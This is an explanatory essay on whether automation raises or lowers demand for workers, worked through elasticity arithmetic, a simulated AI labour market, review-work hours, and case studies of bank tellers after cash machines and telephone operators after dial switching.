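# When automation is forecast to eliminate human work and demand for it grows

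## How automating a task can raise or lower the demand for workers

Automation is the use of machines for work that people did before. People have disputed whether it leaves less work for humans since the first textile mills, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) into offices, hospitals and software companies has revived the dispute. The number of American bank tellers did not fall while banks were installing hundreds of thousands of cash machines, but automated telephone systems left companies with fewer switchboard operators. AI could raise or lower the demand for review work, meaning the paid human work of checking, auditing or supervising what people or machines produce. It adds to the material that someone might check, and it can also do some of the checking.

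### Tasks and occupations

A task is one activity within a job, such as counting out cash or reading a scan. An occupation is a kind of job made up of many tasks, and statistical agencies count workers by occupation. Forecasters tend to start with tasks and add them up, because an engineer can judge whether a machine could do a particular task. Readers can easily mistake the total for a count of lost jobs. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne concluded that 47 per cent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation over the next decade or so. The economist James Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, answered that a computer's ability to do some of a job's tasks does not mean that the job will disappear.

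Estimates about AI have been misread in the same way. Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock calculated in 2023 that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of around 80 per cent of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of roughly 19 per cent. They counted a task as directly "exposed" if access to such a system would at least halve the time it takes. Exposure scores measure where AI could play a part, but they have circulated as lists of doomed jobs. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas describes how a dashboard by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spread online as such a list. Karpathy had made it as a weekend project, using a language model's quick rating of how digital each job is. In *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review of theory and evidence, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues object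 to exposure scores more generally because they measure whether automation is feasible and leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely it is and how fast it comes.

An average exposure score also doesn't show how a job's tasks fit together. If a machine takes over one of a job's twenty tasks, the employer still needs somebody for the other nineteen. But the next machine may eliminate a job that has only one or two tasks, and the employer has more reason to buy that machine because it saves a whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have higher exposure scores. Occupations have rarely been completely automated so far. Bessen finds only one case, elevator operators, among some 270 occupations in the 1950 US census.

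### The effect of a lower price

When a machine takes over part of the work, each unit of the product needs less labour. This causes displacement, meaning a fall in paid human work because machines have taken over tasks. The product also becomes cheaper, so people buy more of it, and making the extra units requires workers.

A short calculation shows which effect is larger. Suppose a unit of some service costs 1, and a part θ of that goes to the workers in question. This part is the labour share of cost. A machine removes a fraction s of the labour in each unit, which lowers the cost to 1 − θs, and competition forces the seller to pass the whole saving on in the price. How far sales respond depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Sales then grow by the factor (1 − θs)^(−ε), while each unit takes only 1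 − s of the labour it took before. Multiplying the two gives the change in employment:

employment after ÷ employment before = (1 − s) × (1 − θs)^(−ε)

Employment stays level when ε equals the break-even elasticity, ln(1 − s) ÷ ln(1 − θs). The table applies this formula to a service where labour is 60 per cent of the cost (θ = 0.6), with prices and employment both starting at 1.

| Labour removed per unit | New price | Employment if ε = 0.5 | if ε = 1 | if ε = 2 | if ε = 3 | Break-even ε |
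|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.02 | 1.46 | about 1.9 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1.03 | about 3.0 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

With an elasticity of 2, employment rises slightly when a machine does half the work, but falls by more than half when it does nine-tenths. This is because rent, materials and equipment still cost 0.4 per unit, so the price cannot fall below that level, while the labour in each unit can fall to zero. Once the machine does all the work, employment is zero at any finite elasticity, even if customers buy far more.

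Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 per cent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans replies that lawyers might equally end up with less legal work and fewer colleagues. In the worked example, everyone keeps a full day's work only if a 54 per cent price cut makes sales grow tenfold.

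The formula rests on assumptions that often don't hold in real markets. It treats the machines as free. If they cost nine-tenths of the wages they save, halving the labour lowers the price by only 3 per cent, and the break-even elasticity rises to about 23. Economists call this "so-so automation". As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, the machine is good enough for firms to adopt but not enough of an improvement on people to make the product much cheaper. The formula also holds wages constant. If growing sales make workers scarce, wages rise, the price falls less, and workers receive part of the benefit as higher pay instead of more jobs. Finally, the formula assumes that elasticity is the same at every price, which is badly wrong over long periods.

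A simpler, widely used rule is that automation adds jobs whenever the elasticity exceeds 1. It comes from models such as the one in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019), where the price is the wage divided by output per worker. Labour is then the entire cost (θ = 1), so the break-even elasticity is exactly 1 for any partial automation. For a service with large costs besides labour, automation can cut jobs even when the elasticity exceeds 1.

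Optimists about AI often present this argument as the Jevons effect. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines would increase coal consumption, because people would find more uses for cheaper power. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, predicts a "Jevons employment effect" in which AI makes professional work cheaper, which enlarges the market for it and so creates jobs. The analogy is imperfect because even an efficient steam engine burns coal, whereas a service may come to need no human labour. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore limits the effect to occupations where demand for the whole bundle of tasks responds strongly to price and technology is a poor substitute for the human part of the bundle.

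### Cotton weaving in the nineteenth century

Weaving met both conditions for a long time. According to Bessen, power looms automated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs increased. Because each yard then took a fiftieth of the labour, total weaving hours could grow only if output rose more than fiftyfold.

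Bessen's more technical work gives lower figures for the saving. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, finds that an American weaver in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth in an hour as a weaver a century earlier, a saving of about 96 per cent. The 2019 chapter estimates that labour productivity in cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold. Demand therefore grew more than productivity on any of these figures, though part of its growth came from a larger and richer population rather than from lower prices.

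With θ = 0.6, 98 per cent of the labour gone and other costs unchanged, the break-even elasticity is 4.4, about double the 2.13 that Bessen estimates for cotton cloth in 1810. But mechanical spinning had also cut the price of yarn, and over two centuries the price of cloth fell roughly in proportion to the labour in it. The rule with a break-even of 1 fits such an industry better than one whose other costs do not change.

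The growth ended because people eventually had enough cloth. In Bessen's model, a buyer has many possible uses for cloth and buys it for every use worth more than the price. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal and draperies much less. When cloth is expensive, most people can't afford it for most uses, so a price cut leads them to buy much more. When it is cheap, people already have clothes and draperies, so a further cut adds little to sales. Bessen's estimates, which he describes as very rough, show the elasticity of demand for cotton falling from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for motor vehicles from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. At 0.02, doubling output per hour eliminates almost half the jobs. American mills weaving broad cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Foreign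 competition caused part of the drop, especially after the mid-1990s.

The jobs that grew were also different from the ones the machines had destroyed. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how, in Britain, fewer power-loom workers on lower wages displaced several hundred thousand skilled handloom weavers within a few decades. The two accounts are compatible because Bessen counts factory jobs, mainly in the United States, while Acemoglu and Johnson follow the artisans. A forecaster in 1800 could have correctly predicted both ruin for handloom weavers and more jobs in weaving.

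### The work that remains, and new work

Demand for cloth helped weavers only because power looms still needed people to run them. The first power looms took over raising and lowering the threads, throwing the shuttle and pressing each new thread into place. People still had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken threads and notice a fault before it spoiled the cloth. Bessen shows that much depended on these workers, since a new weaver might keep a loom running only 20 per cent of the time. Skilled weavers went from running one handloom to running two power looms, and by 1902 they ran seven or eight. This is an example of complementarity, in which a machine makes the remaining human work more valuable or increases demand for it. Factory wages nevertheless stagnated for decades, and weavers' pay pulled ahead of other workers' only late in the nineteenth century.

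Gans and Goldfarb (2026) express this idea mathematically in *O-Ring Automation*. They model a job as a set of essential tasks whose qualities multiply, so doing one task badly spoils the whole product. The quality of each task depends on how much time the worker spends on it. Suppose a worker divides eight hours equally between two tasks, and a machine takes over one of them and does it just as well. The worker can then spend all eight hours on the other task, which doubles its quality and the value of the product. Counting the tasks exposed to automation would have suggested that half the job was gone. The result gives a reason for pay to rise, but the number of jobs still depends on whether customers want the additional output.

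Pay and employment can move in opposite directions, depending on which tasks a machine takes over. Gans draws on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson for this point. When software removes the routine part of an accounting clerk's day, the remaining work demands more expertise and fewer people qualify for it, so wages can rise as employment falls. But if a machine removes the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, and employment may grow at lower pay.

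Technology also creates tasks that nobody did before. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect and say it counteracts displacement. The effect is large over long periods. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. But its size varies, and Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. New tasks may also go to people other than the workers who were displaced. Bessen, in *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job*, gives the example of typesetters, who lost their work to graphic designers with computers.

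### A simulated labour market with AI workers

The formula leaves out hiring and firing, which Fofanah (2026) simulates in *Displacement Is Endogenous*. In the simulation, 300 people and AI systems apply for jobs at 25 firms, each of which starts with eight positions. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, add positions when they expect to sell enough to justify them, and may dismiss a person if an AI system would save enough money. In the main version, AI costs 70 per cent of a human wage. Fofanah ran each setting 30 times and compared the results with runs without AI.

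AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points at a low elasticity of 1.5 and by 4.1 points at a middle value of 2. At high values of 4 and 8, the increases were 0.7 and 0.3 points, the last too small to distinguish from zero. AI ended up with about a third of the jobs in every case, so the differences in unemployment came from how much firms expanded. When Fofanah prevented firms from adding positions, unemployment rose by 23.7 points.

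People fared worse when AI was more expensive. When AI cost the same as a human worker, it raised unemployment by 9.2 percentage points, because firms expanded less and AI still got many of the openings by applying for more of them. Firms dismissed nobody in that version, so the whole increase came from people they did not hire.

These results come from a model, and Fofanah stresses that its wages are fixed and its parameters are stylised. An AI worker in the simulation takes over a whole position, so the simulation cannot capture complementarity between AI and human workers. That may be why human employment did not rise at any elasticity. The elasticities also are not comparable with Bessen's figures for whole industries, because they describe demand facing a single firm, which can usually win customers from rivals by cutting its price.

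### Hours of review work

For review work the quantity of labour follows from an identity, an equation true by definition:

hours of review = volume × share sent to people × time per item

The hours of human review depend on the volume of items that need a decision, the share sent to people rather than decided by a machine, and the time people spend on each. Suppose a company handles 100,000 items a month and sends a tenth of them to people, who spend six minutes on each. That takes 1,000 hours. If AI raises the volume to 500,000 and takes over the easy cases, so that people see only 3 per cent of items but spend eight minutes on each, the hours double to 2,000. If people see 1 per cent instead, the hours fall to about 670, even though the company handles five times as many items.

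AI can change all three terms at once. Cheaper production raises the volume, and better automatic checks lower the share of items sent to people. Time per item may rise because the remaining cases are the difficult ones, or fall because the machine has already assembled the evidence. A forecast that review work will grow because machines produce more output is therefore based on volume alone. With an autonomous system, meaning one whose operator lets it give a final result that no person checks, the share is zero, so higher volume adds no review work.

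### What counts as demand for workers

The identity can describe two quantities that people often confuse. The need for review is the amount of checking required to meet a stated standard of safety or quality. Paid demand is the amount of checking that someone hires people to do. If a standard requires people to examine 5 per cent of items and the company pays for 1 per cent, the need is five times the paid demand, and only the paid demand appears in employment statistics. Even if machine output badly needs human checking, that need may be a poor guide to how many people will have jobs as checkers. Estimating that number also requires knowing who would pay for the checking and whether a law, a customer or an insurer obliges them to.

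An occupation can grow after a new technology arrives for reasons unrelated to the technology. Changes in population, incomes, regulation or government budgets may have added work, perhaps more than the technology removed. Measuring the technology's effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. The causes of job losses are hard to identify for the same reason. A review by Brookings, a research institute in Washington, cites work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. The fall began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and they argue that rising interest rates explain its timing better than AI does.

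The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion. The number of people in an occupation can hold steady while their hours or pay collapse. An occupation can gain workers but lose its share of total employment if the rest of the workforce grows faster. A shrinking occupation can have many vacancies because people are leaving it. The date of the measurement matters too. British weavers gained at first because mechanisation made spun cotton cheaper, but they lost out once factory weaving machines became dominant (MIT Stone Center, 2026).

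Labour's share of output is another measure, and it need not move with wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that a falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. Payroll data also have gaps. Gans points out that two jobs with the same pay and paid hours may differ in the mix of tasks and in the time people actually work.

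## Bank tellers, cash machines and mobile banking

Bank tellers cash cheques, take deposits and hand out money at the counter. In 1969 Chemical Bank installed the first American cash machine, or automated teller machine (ATM), at a branch on Long Island. MX (2020), a financial technology company, cites a 1973 New York Times article for the prediction that ATMs would replace up to 75 per cent of tellers.

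The idea that cash machines replace workers lasted for decades. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 that computers tend to replace the routine tasks of mid-skill workers such as bookkeepers, clerks and bank tellers. President Barack Obama still used the cash machine as an example in 2011, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. Bessen (2015) notes in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* that people sometimes take it as the model case of technology replacing workers.

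Banks were slow to install cash machines. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (1976) cited an industry estimate of about 4,000, and *Depositors banking on machines*, in The Christian Science Monitor, put the number at about 20,000 in 1981. The economics site econlife (2015) gives 60,000 for 1985 and 352,000 for 2002, and Brookings later counted over 500,000. Over roughly the same period, the number of tellers doubled, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* (Lewis, 2026).

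### Two ways of counting tellers

FRED's *Employed full time*, a series in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives 332,000 tellers for 2010, little more than half of Lewis's figure. The series counts only full-time employees and is based on a survey of households, while Lewis's figure covers all tellers, including part-timers. Bessen charts the same rise from census records and a government survey of occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, a page in the US government's handbook of occupations, gives the latest count of all tellers, 339,200 for 2025.

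| Year | All tellers | Full-time tellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | just under 300,000 | – |
| 1985 | 500,000 | – |
| 2000 | – | 274,000 |
| 2002 | 527,000 | 279,000 |
| 2007 | – | 342,000 |
| 2010 | about 600,000 | 332,000 |
| 2015 | – | 264,000 |
| 2019 | – | 241,000 |
| 2022 | – | 164,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 183,000 |
| 2035 (projection) | 294,500 | – |

Full-time tellers made up 53 to 55 per cent of all tellers in 2002, 2010 and 2025, so the two counts fell by similar amounts from 2010 to 2025, by 45 per cent for full-time tellers and 43 per cent for all tellers. Comparing 600,000 in 2010 with 164,000 in 2022 gives a misleading fall of 73 per cent, because the first figure covers all tellers and the second only full-time ones. The full-time series is the better guide to timing because it has a figure for every year since 2000, and "full-time tellers" below always refers to it. It fluctuates,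 for instance from 209,000 in 2017 to 240,000 in 2018, so a change over a single year means little.

The rise in teller numbers was also uneven. By 1985, when the country had 60,000 cash machines, banks had added about 200,000 tellers, two-thirds of the increase up to 2010. Over the next 17 years the number of machines grew almost sixfold, while the number of tellers grew by 5 per cent. Bessen says total bank employment rose sharply from the 1970s to the early 1980s, partly because of deregulation, and then fell through the 1990s after a wave of failures among savings and loan associations.

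Economists writing during that fall did not think banking jobs had survived automation unharmed. Craig (1997), in *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?*, described a strongly growing industry whose employment had "dropped considerably in the last decade". Morisi (1996), in *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, blamed bank failures and mergers for part of the decline and thought cash machines might have contributed. Both wrote about bank employees in general, whose numbers can fall while the number of tellers holds steady.

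New job titles can also change the number of workers counted as tellers. CU Times (2009) describes a credit union, a bank owned by its members, that had 75 tellers in 1991 and 33 in 1996. The tellers had kept their jobs, but the credit union had widened their work and renamed them member service representatives.

### The standard explanation and its arithmetic

Bessen gives the best-known explanation for the survival of tellers. Cash machines allowed banks to run branches with fewer tellers, so the average urban branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 (21 in MX) to 13 in 2004. Because branches were now cheaper to run, banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. This is the argument about price and demand applied to branches, with the banks as the buyers.

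Bessen adds that the tellers' remaining tasks became more valuable. Tellers spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, to whom the bank could sell profitable services. An executive at PNC Bank told Marketplace (2017) that conversations in branches had turned to marriages, house purchases and retirement. Lewis reports some evidence that banks have been hiring more tellers with college degrees and paying them more.

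Banks also had reasons besides replacing tellers to install cash machines. In a Visa survey cited by CNN Money (2004), 92 per cent of respondents called convenient access to a cash machine a critical factor in choosing a bank. One credit union in the CU Times article put the average cost of a transaction at $1.97 with a teller and 86 cents at a machine, but found that as many people as before came into the lobby. Some of the transactions at machines were therefore probably ones that no teller would have handled.

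However, Bessen's branch figures imply that the number of tellers fell rather than grew. With 43 per cent more branches and 13 tellers in each instead of 20, teller employment would have fallen by about 7 per cent (1.43 × 13/20 = 0.93). The rounder figures often quoted, 40 per cent more branches and a fall from 21 tellers per branch to 13, give a drop of about 13 per cent. To keep the number of tellers level as staffing fell from 20 to 13 per branch, banks would have needed 54 per cent more branches.

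Both of Bessen's figures match those in *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008), a Federal Reserve working paper. In that paper, the fall from 20 to 13 is in all employees per branch, not just tellers. The 43 per cent rise in branches from 1988 to 2006 covers only commercial banks. Many of their new branches replaced those of savings associations, either because a commercial bank bought the association or because it entered the same market. Across both kinds of institution, the number of urban branches rose by only 13 per cent.

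Savings associations had smaller branches, with about 13 employees each in 1988 and 12 in 2004. If we assume for illustration that they began with half as many urban branches as commercial banks, the total staff of urban branches fell by about 18 per cent. Staff at commercial banks' rural branches also fell, by 19 per cent, because the number of branches rose by 27 per cent but staff per branch dropped from 22 to 14.

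If branch staff shrank while the number of tellers did not, tellers must have become a larger share of the staff, or the additional tellers must have worked somewhere else. Banks may have moved clerical work out of the branches, or tellers may have taken over work from colleagues. Bessen's statistics for US occupations between 1980 and 2013 make it plausible that tellers took over such work. Employment grew about 0.9 per cent a year faster in an occupation with average computer use than in one with none, but other occupations in the same industry lost jobs as a result, and the net effect on total employment was close to zero. Credit unions, which Hannan and Hanweck leave out, also employ tellers.

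The number of tellers grew most before 1985 and after 2000, but the figures for branches begin in 1988. Between 2000 and 2007, the number of full-time tellers rose by 25 per cent. Brookings found 18 per cent more branches in 2017 than in 2000 and slightly more in 2017 than in 2007, so the number of branches must have grown by less than 18 per cent between 2000 and 2007. The number of full-time tellers per branch therefore rose over that period, whereas the standard explanation describes a fall.

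### Branching laws, population and income

In the 1980s and 1990s, many American states relaxed their restrictions on where banks could open branches. In Illinois, which had been one of the stricter states, the number of banking offices rose by about 66 per cent between 1994 and 2006, compared with 27 per cent for commercial bank offices nationally. The changes let banks open branches they had already wanted, regardless of cash machines.

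Hannan and Hanweck estimated the size of this effect by following 318 urban markets from 1988 to 2004. Their method controls for permanent differences between markets and for nationwide changes in each year. Permission to open branches throughout a state was associated with about 10 per cent more branches in urban markets and 5 per cent more in rural ones. In the cities, a 10 per cent larger population was associated with 7 per cent more branches, and 10 per cent higher income per head with 6 per cent more. Worse traffic also raised the number of branches, presumably because customers wanted one closer to home.

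Growth in population and income could account for the increase in branches without cash machines as a cause. Between 1988 and 2005 the US population grew by 21 per cent and real disposable income by nearly 66 per cent. Applying the urban estimates to those totals gives about 38 per cent more branches, before any allowance for deregulation, whereas the actual increase was 13 per cent. The extrapolation is rough because differences between cities are an imperfect guide to changes in the whole country.

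Cash machines may still have led banks to open some branches while mergers, failures and online banking closed others. Hannan and Hanweck could not measure technology directly, but they found that the markets where branches grew fastest also had the largest falls in staff per branch, which is what we would expect if machines had made small branches worth opening. They do not claim that one caused the other, and machines were not the only reason for smaller staffs. Radecki's *Potential Employment Effects of the Restructuring of Retail Banking* (1997) described how the largest banks were replacing traditional branches with ones inside supermarkets.

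The case is good evidence that a machine can take over a large part of an occupation's tasks without shrinking the occupation for several decades. It is much weaker evidence that the machine created jobs, because most of the job growth came before the machines were common, and laws, population and income can account for the later increase in branches.

### The decline since 2010

Bessen's article appeared in March 2015 with a chart that ended in 2010. By March 2015, the number of full-time tellers had fallen by a fifth from its 2010 level. It fell to 164,000 in 2022, just under half the 2010 figure, and had recovered only to 183,000 by 2025.

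At first banks cut tellers without cutting many branches. The number of full-time tellers, averaged over three years to smooth out the survey's jumps, fell by 31 per cent between 2007 and 2017, although Brookings found slightly more branches at the end of that decade than at the beginning. Counts of branches differ, however, and econlife reported in 2015 that the number was at a ten-year low. Closures mattered more later. *Where's the Branch?*, a Federal Reserve study by Adams and Sherlund, finds that the number of branches fell by 19 per cent from 2014 to 2024. The number of full-time tellers fell by 39 per cent over the same years. If every surviving branch had kept its tellers, closures alone would have caused about half of that loss.

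The usual explanation for the loss of teller jobs is that customers moved to their phones. Check 21, a law of 2003, helped make it possible to deposit a cheque by photographing it. A cash machine takes over some of what a customer does at a branch, but a banking app can remove the reason for going there. The writer David Oks generalises from this contrast that jobs disappear because of new ways of working, not because tasks are automated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also attributes branch closures to online banking and mobile deposits, but it expects automation inside the branch to eliminate more jobs. It points to machines that can issue debit cards, and to video kiosks that let one teller serve customers at several locations.

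Tellers were becoming less busy before mobile banking was widespread, so smartphones cannot have started the decline. According to data from FMSI, which sells branch-management tools to banks, reported by The Financial Brand, transactions per teller hour fell from roughly 20 in 2003 to barely 15 in 2013. Card payments probably contributed, since people who pay by card need less cash, and online banking on computers probably did too. These changes overlapped with the spread of mobile banking, and national totals cannot show how much each contributed.

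Mergers explain the timing of the decline in tellers less well. The ABA Banking Journal (2021), published by the American Bankers Association, reports that mergers contributed to a fall of nearly 50 per cent in the number of banks between 2000 and 2020. Buyers mostly kept the branches they acquired and closed those that overlapped with their own. The number of full-time tellers rose during the first seven years of this period, so mergers alone are unlikely to have caused the later decline. They did, however, give banks more overlapping branches to close once fewer customers came in.

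Low interest rates may also help explain the fall in branch numbers. A bank opens branches to collect deposits, which it lends or invests. Hannan and Hanweck found that urban markets had about 3 per cent fewer branches when the return on those investments was 10 per cent lower. By that estimate, a fall of a third in the return would go with about 12 per cent fewer branches. Rates were very low for most of the decade after the 2008 financial crisis, so banks would have had less reason to pay for branches even if customers' habits had stayed the same.

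The decline in teller jobs began before the pandemic, but the pandemic accelerated it. The number of full-time tellers fell by 91,000 between 2010 and 2019 and by another 77,000 between 2019 and 2022. MX reports that mobile deposits at Citi, one of the largest US banks, rose by 84 per cent early in the pandemic. Because the pandemic pushed customers towards mobile banking, the effects of the two on teller jobs after 2020 are hard to separate. Most of the jobs had not come back by 2025, which suggests that many customers kept their new habits.

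Mobile banking probably caused much of the decline, especially since the mid-2010s, but these figures don't show how much. A stronger test would compare places where customers adopted mobile banking early with similar places where they adopted it late. *Did Local Factors Contribute to the Decline in Bank Branches?* (2019), an article from the Kansas City Fed, treated the role of local conditions as an open question.

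### Pay and projections

Tellers' pay rose as their numbers fell. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median teller earned $32,620 a year in May 2020 and $43,030 in May 2025. Without adjusting for inflation, this was a rise of 32 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the median worker in all occupations. Tellers' median pay therefore rose from 78 to 84 per cent of the median for all workers. Pay may have risen because the job lost its simplest tasks and became more skilled, or because employers competed for low-paid workers after the pandemic.

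The government has correctly projected a decline in teller jobs but underestimated its size. The Bureau expected the number of tellers to fall by 12 per cent between 2018 and 2028, but the number of full-time tellers had already fallen by 24 per cent by 2025. It now projects a loss of 44,700 jobs, or 13 per cent, between 2025 and 2035, the eighth-largest loss in its table of *Occupations with the largest job declines*. Banks would still have about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. The Bureau projects 294,500 tellers in 2035, close to the number in 1970, three years before the New York Times article.

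## Telephone operators and mechanical switching

The dial telephone took over nearly everything an operator did on an ordinary local call, whereas a cash machine takes over some of what a bank teller does. The operator's occupation eventually almost disappeared. *Goodbye, operator* (2019), a history in the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's magazine *Econ Focus*, puts the number of American operators at about 342,000 in the mid-twentieth century. By 2019 the telecommunications industry employed 1,460 operators.

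### How operators connected a call

Every subscriber's line ran to a switchboard at a local telephone exchange. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how operators handled a call. When someone wanted to make a call, a small lamp lit up on the board, and an operator at an "A" position asked for the number. She could sometimes connect the call by plugging a wire into the right socket. Usually she passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. Some calls needed a third operator to reach the right exchange. The A operator also monitored the call, timed it and wrote the billing ticket. At busy times an A operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour, and a B operator 800 to 1,000.

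Mechanical switching divided this work between the caller and a machine. The caller dialled the number, and each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange until they completed a circuit to the other telephone. Nobody at the exchange had to hear the number, find the line or plug in a wire. The communications scholar Milton Mueller points out in Econ Focus that some of the operator's labour moved to the customer. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

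### Why AT&T waited thirty years

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first automatic switch in 1889. A few small independent companies adopted it, especially in rural areas where it was hard to keep operators on duty at all hours. AT&T, whose regional subsidiaries made up the Bell System and dominated the American market, did not install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the country, and operators made up over half its workforce.

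One reason for the delay was that the machines AT&T tested in the early 1900s neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that AT&T also had to change much of the rest of its business, because it had built so many activities around operators. Its telephones had no dials. Its big-city directories listed subscribers by an exchange name and four digits, which a caller could say to an operator but not dial. Operators timed calls for billing and helped people who did not know the number they wanted. Regulators had approved prices based on the costs of a manual system. AT&T solved the numbering problem by matching letters to the digits on the dial, so callers could dial a three-character code for the exchange.

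Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show why a firm might leave such a central task alone. Each activity in the firm, such as billing, requires a task of its own and a common task, which here is switching calls. Automating either task lowers the activity's cost by α/2, and using the same kind of technology for both lowers it by a further β. The cost of each activity is then:

- 1 − β if people do both tasks
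- 1 − α/2 if the firm automates only the common task
- 1 − α − β if the firm automates both

For example, if α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, the three costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Automating only the switching would make the firm worse off, even if the machines were free. Automating everything would cut running costs by almost a quarter, but the firm would have to pay for many changes at once.

AT&T's history fits this account, although we can't tell from one company's records how much of the delay came from reorganisation and how much from poor machines. American regulation is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay, because in Britain and Australia, where state postal services ran the telephones, more than 60 years also passed between the first automatic exchange and the closure of the last manual one.

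### The rising cost of manual switching

AT&T eventually turned to machines because its network was becoming too large for manual switchboards. A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and just over a billion for 45,000. In a small town, one operator could reach every line. A large city needed many exchanges, so more calls passed through several operators, and each operator had more exchange names and switchboard positions to learn. The labour needed therefore grew faster than the number of calls.

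Feigenbaum and Gross model this by assuming that the cost of manual switching grows with the number of possible connections, so that doubling the subscribers roughly quadruples the cost. That is probably too steep, because most subscribers never call each other. In the national figures that they reproduce, the industry had 12.7 employees per million calls in both 1907 and 1922, although the number of women employed per million calls rose from 7.8 in 1917 to 8.4 in 1922. The increase could have been sharper in the big cities, where AT&T's engineers saw the problem.

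Rising wages may also have changed AT&T's mind. Econ Focus names wage inflation during and after the First World War as probably the main reason. Feigenbaum and Gross find that cities where more young women had jobs, a rough sign of a tight labour market, did not switch earlier. But a nationwide rise in wages could have persuaded AT&T to automate without affecting which cities went first. AT&T's own records mention both rising wages and a shortage of suitable operators. According to a 1930 internal memo, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

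In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended mechanical switching for large cities and predicted it would cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 per cent. The share of Bell telephones with dial service reached 32 per cent in 1930 and 60 per cent in 1940. By then 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities studied had at least some dial service, compared with 7 per cent of those outside the top 500, which had less to gain. Congress heard a warning in 1940 that machines would take over the telephone service completely "in a few years", but the last manual exchange in the Bell System, on Santa Catalina Island in California, did not close until 1978.

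### Comparing cities before and after the change

Because cities switched at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) could measure what happened to workers in *Answering the Call of Automation*. They used an AT&T list and over 26,000 newspaper pages to date each city's "cutover", when technicians cut the wires from the manual switchboard and connected them to the machine. Their main sample is limited to cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because cities of that size usually switched all at once. Of the 2,845 cities in the sample, 261 had a cutover before the April 1940 census.

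They compared changes in women's employment around each cutover with changes over the same years in cities that had not switched, allowing larger and smaller cities to follow different trends. The timing of a city's switch was partly chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. Before the cutovers, young women's employment rates had also followed similar paths in both groups of cities, which makes it more likely that the cutovers caused the later differences.

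After a cutover, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 per cent. AT&T hired mostly from this group. Using somewhat different controls, Feigenbaum and Gross find smaller effects in their study of the company. Their estimates, converted from logarithms to percentages, imply a fall of about 41 per cent among operators aged 16 to 25 and 28 per cent among older ones. Older operators were better protected because the remaining calls were more complex and required experience.

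### Young women who entered the labour market later

The table shows how the share of working women in this group who held each job changed after a cutover, in percentage points.

| Occupation | Ages 16–25 | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 | +0.49 | +0.55 |
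| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Sales clerks | +0.08 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Other office clerks | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.31 |

Restaurant and secretarial work together made up for most of the lost operator jobs. The changes for sales clerks and other office clerks are too small to distinguish from zero. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less, and the youngest women were the most likely to take restaurant jobs. The typical pay of the occupations that women aged 16 to 20 worked in fell by about 2 per cent.

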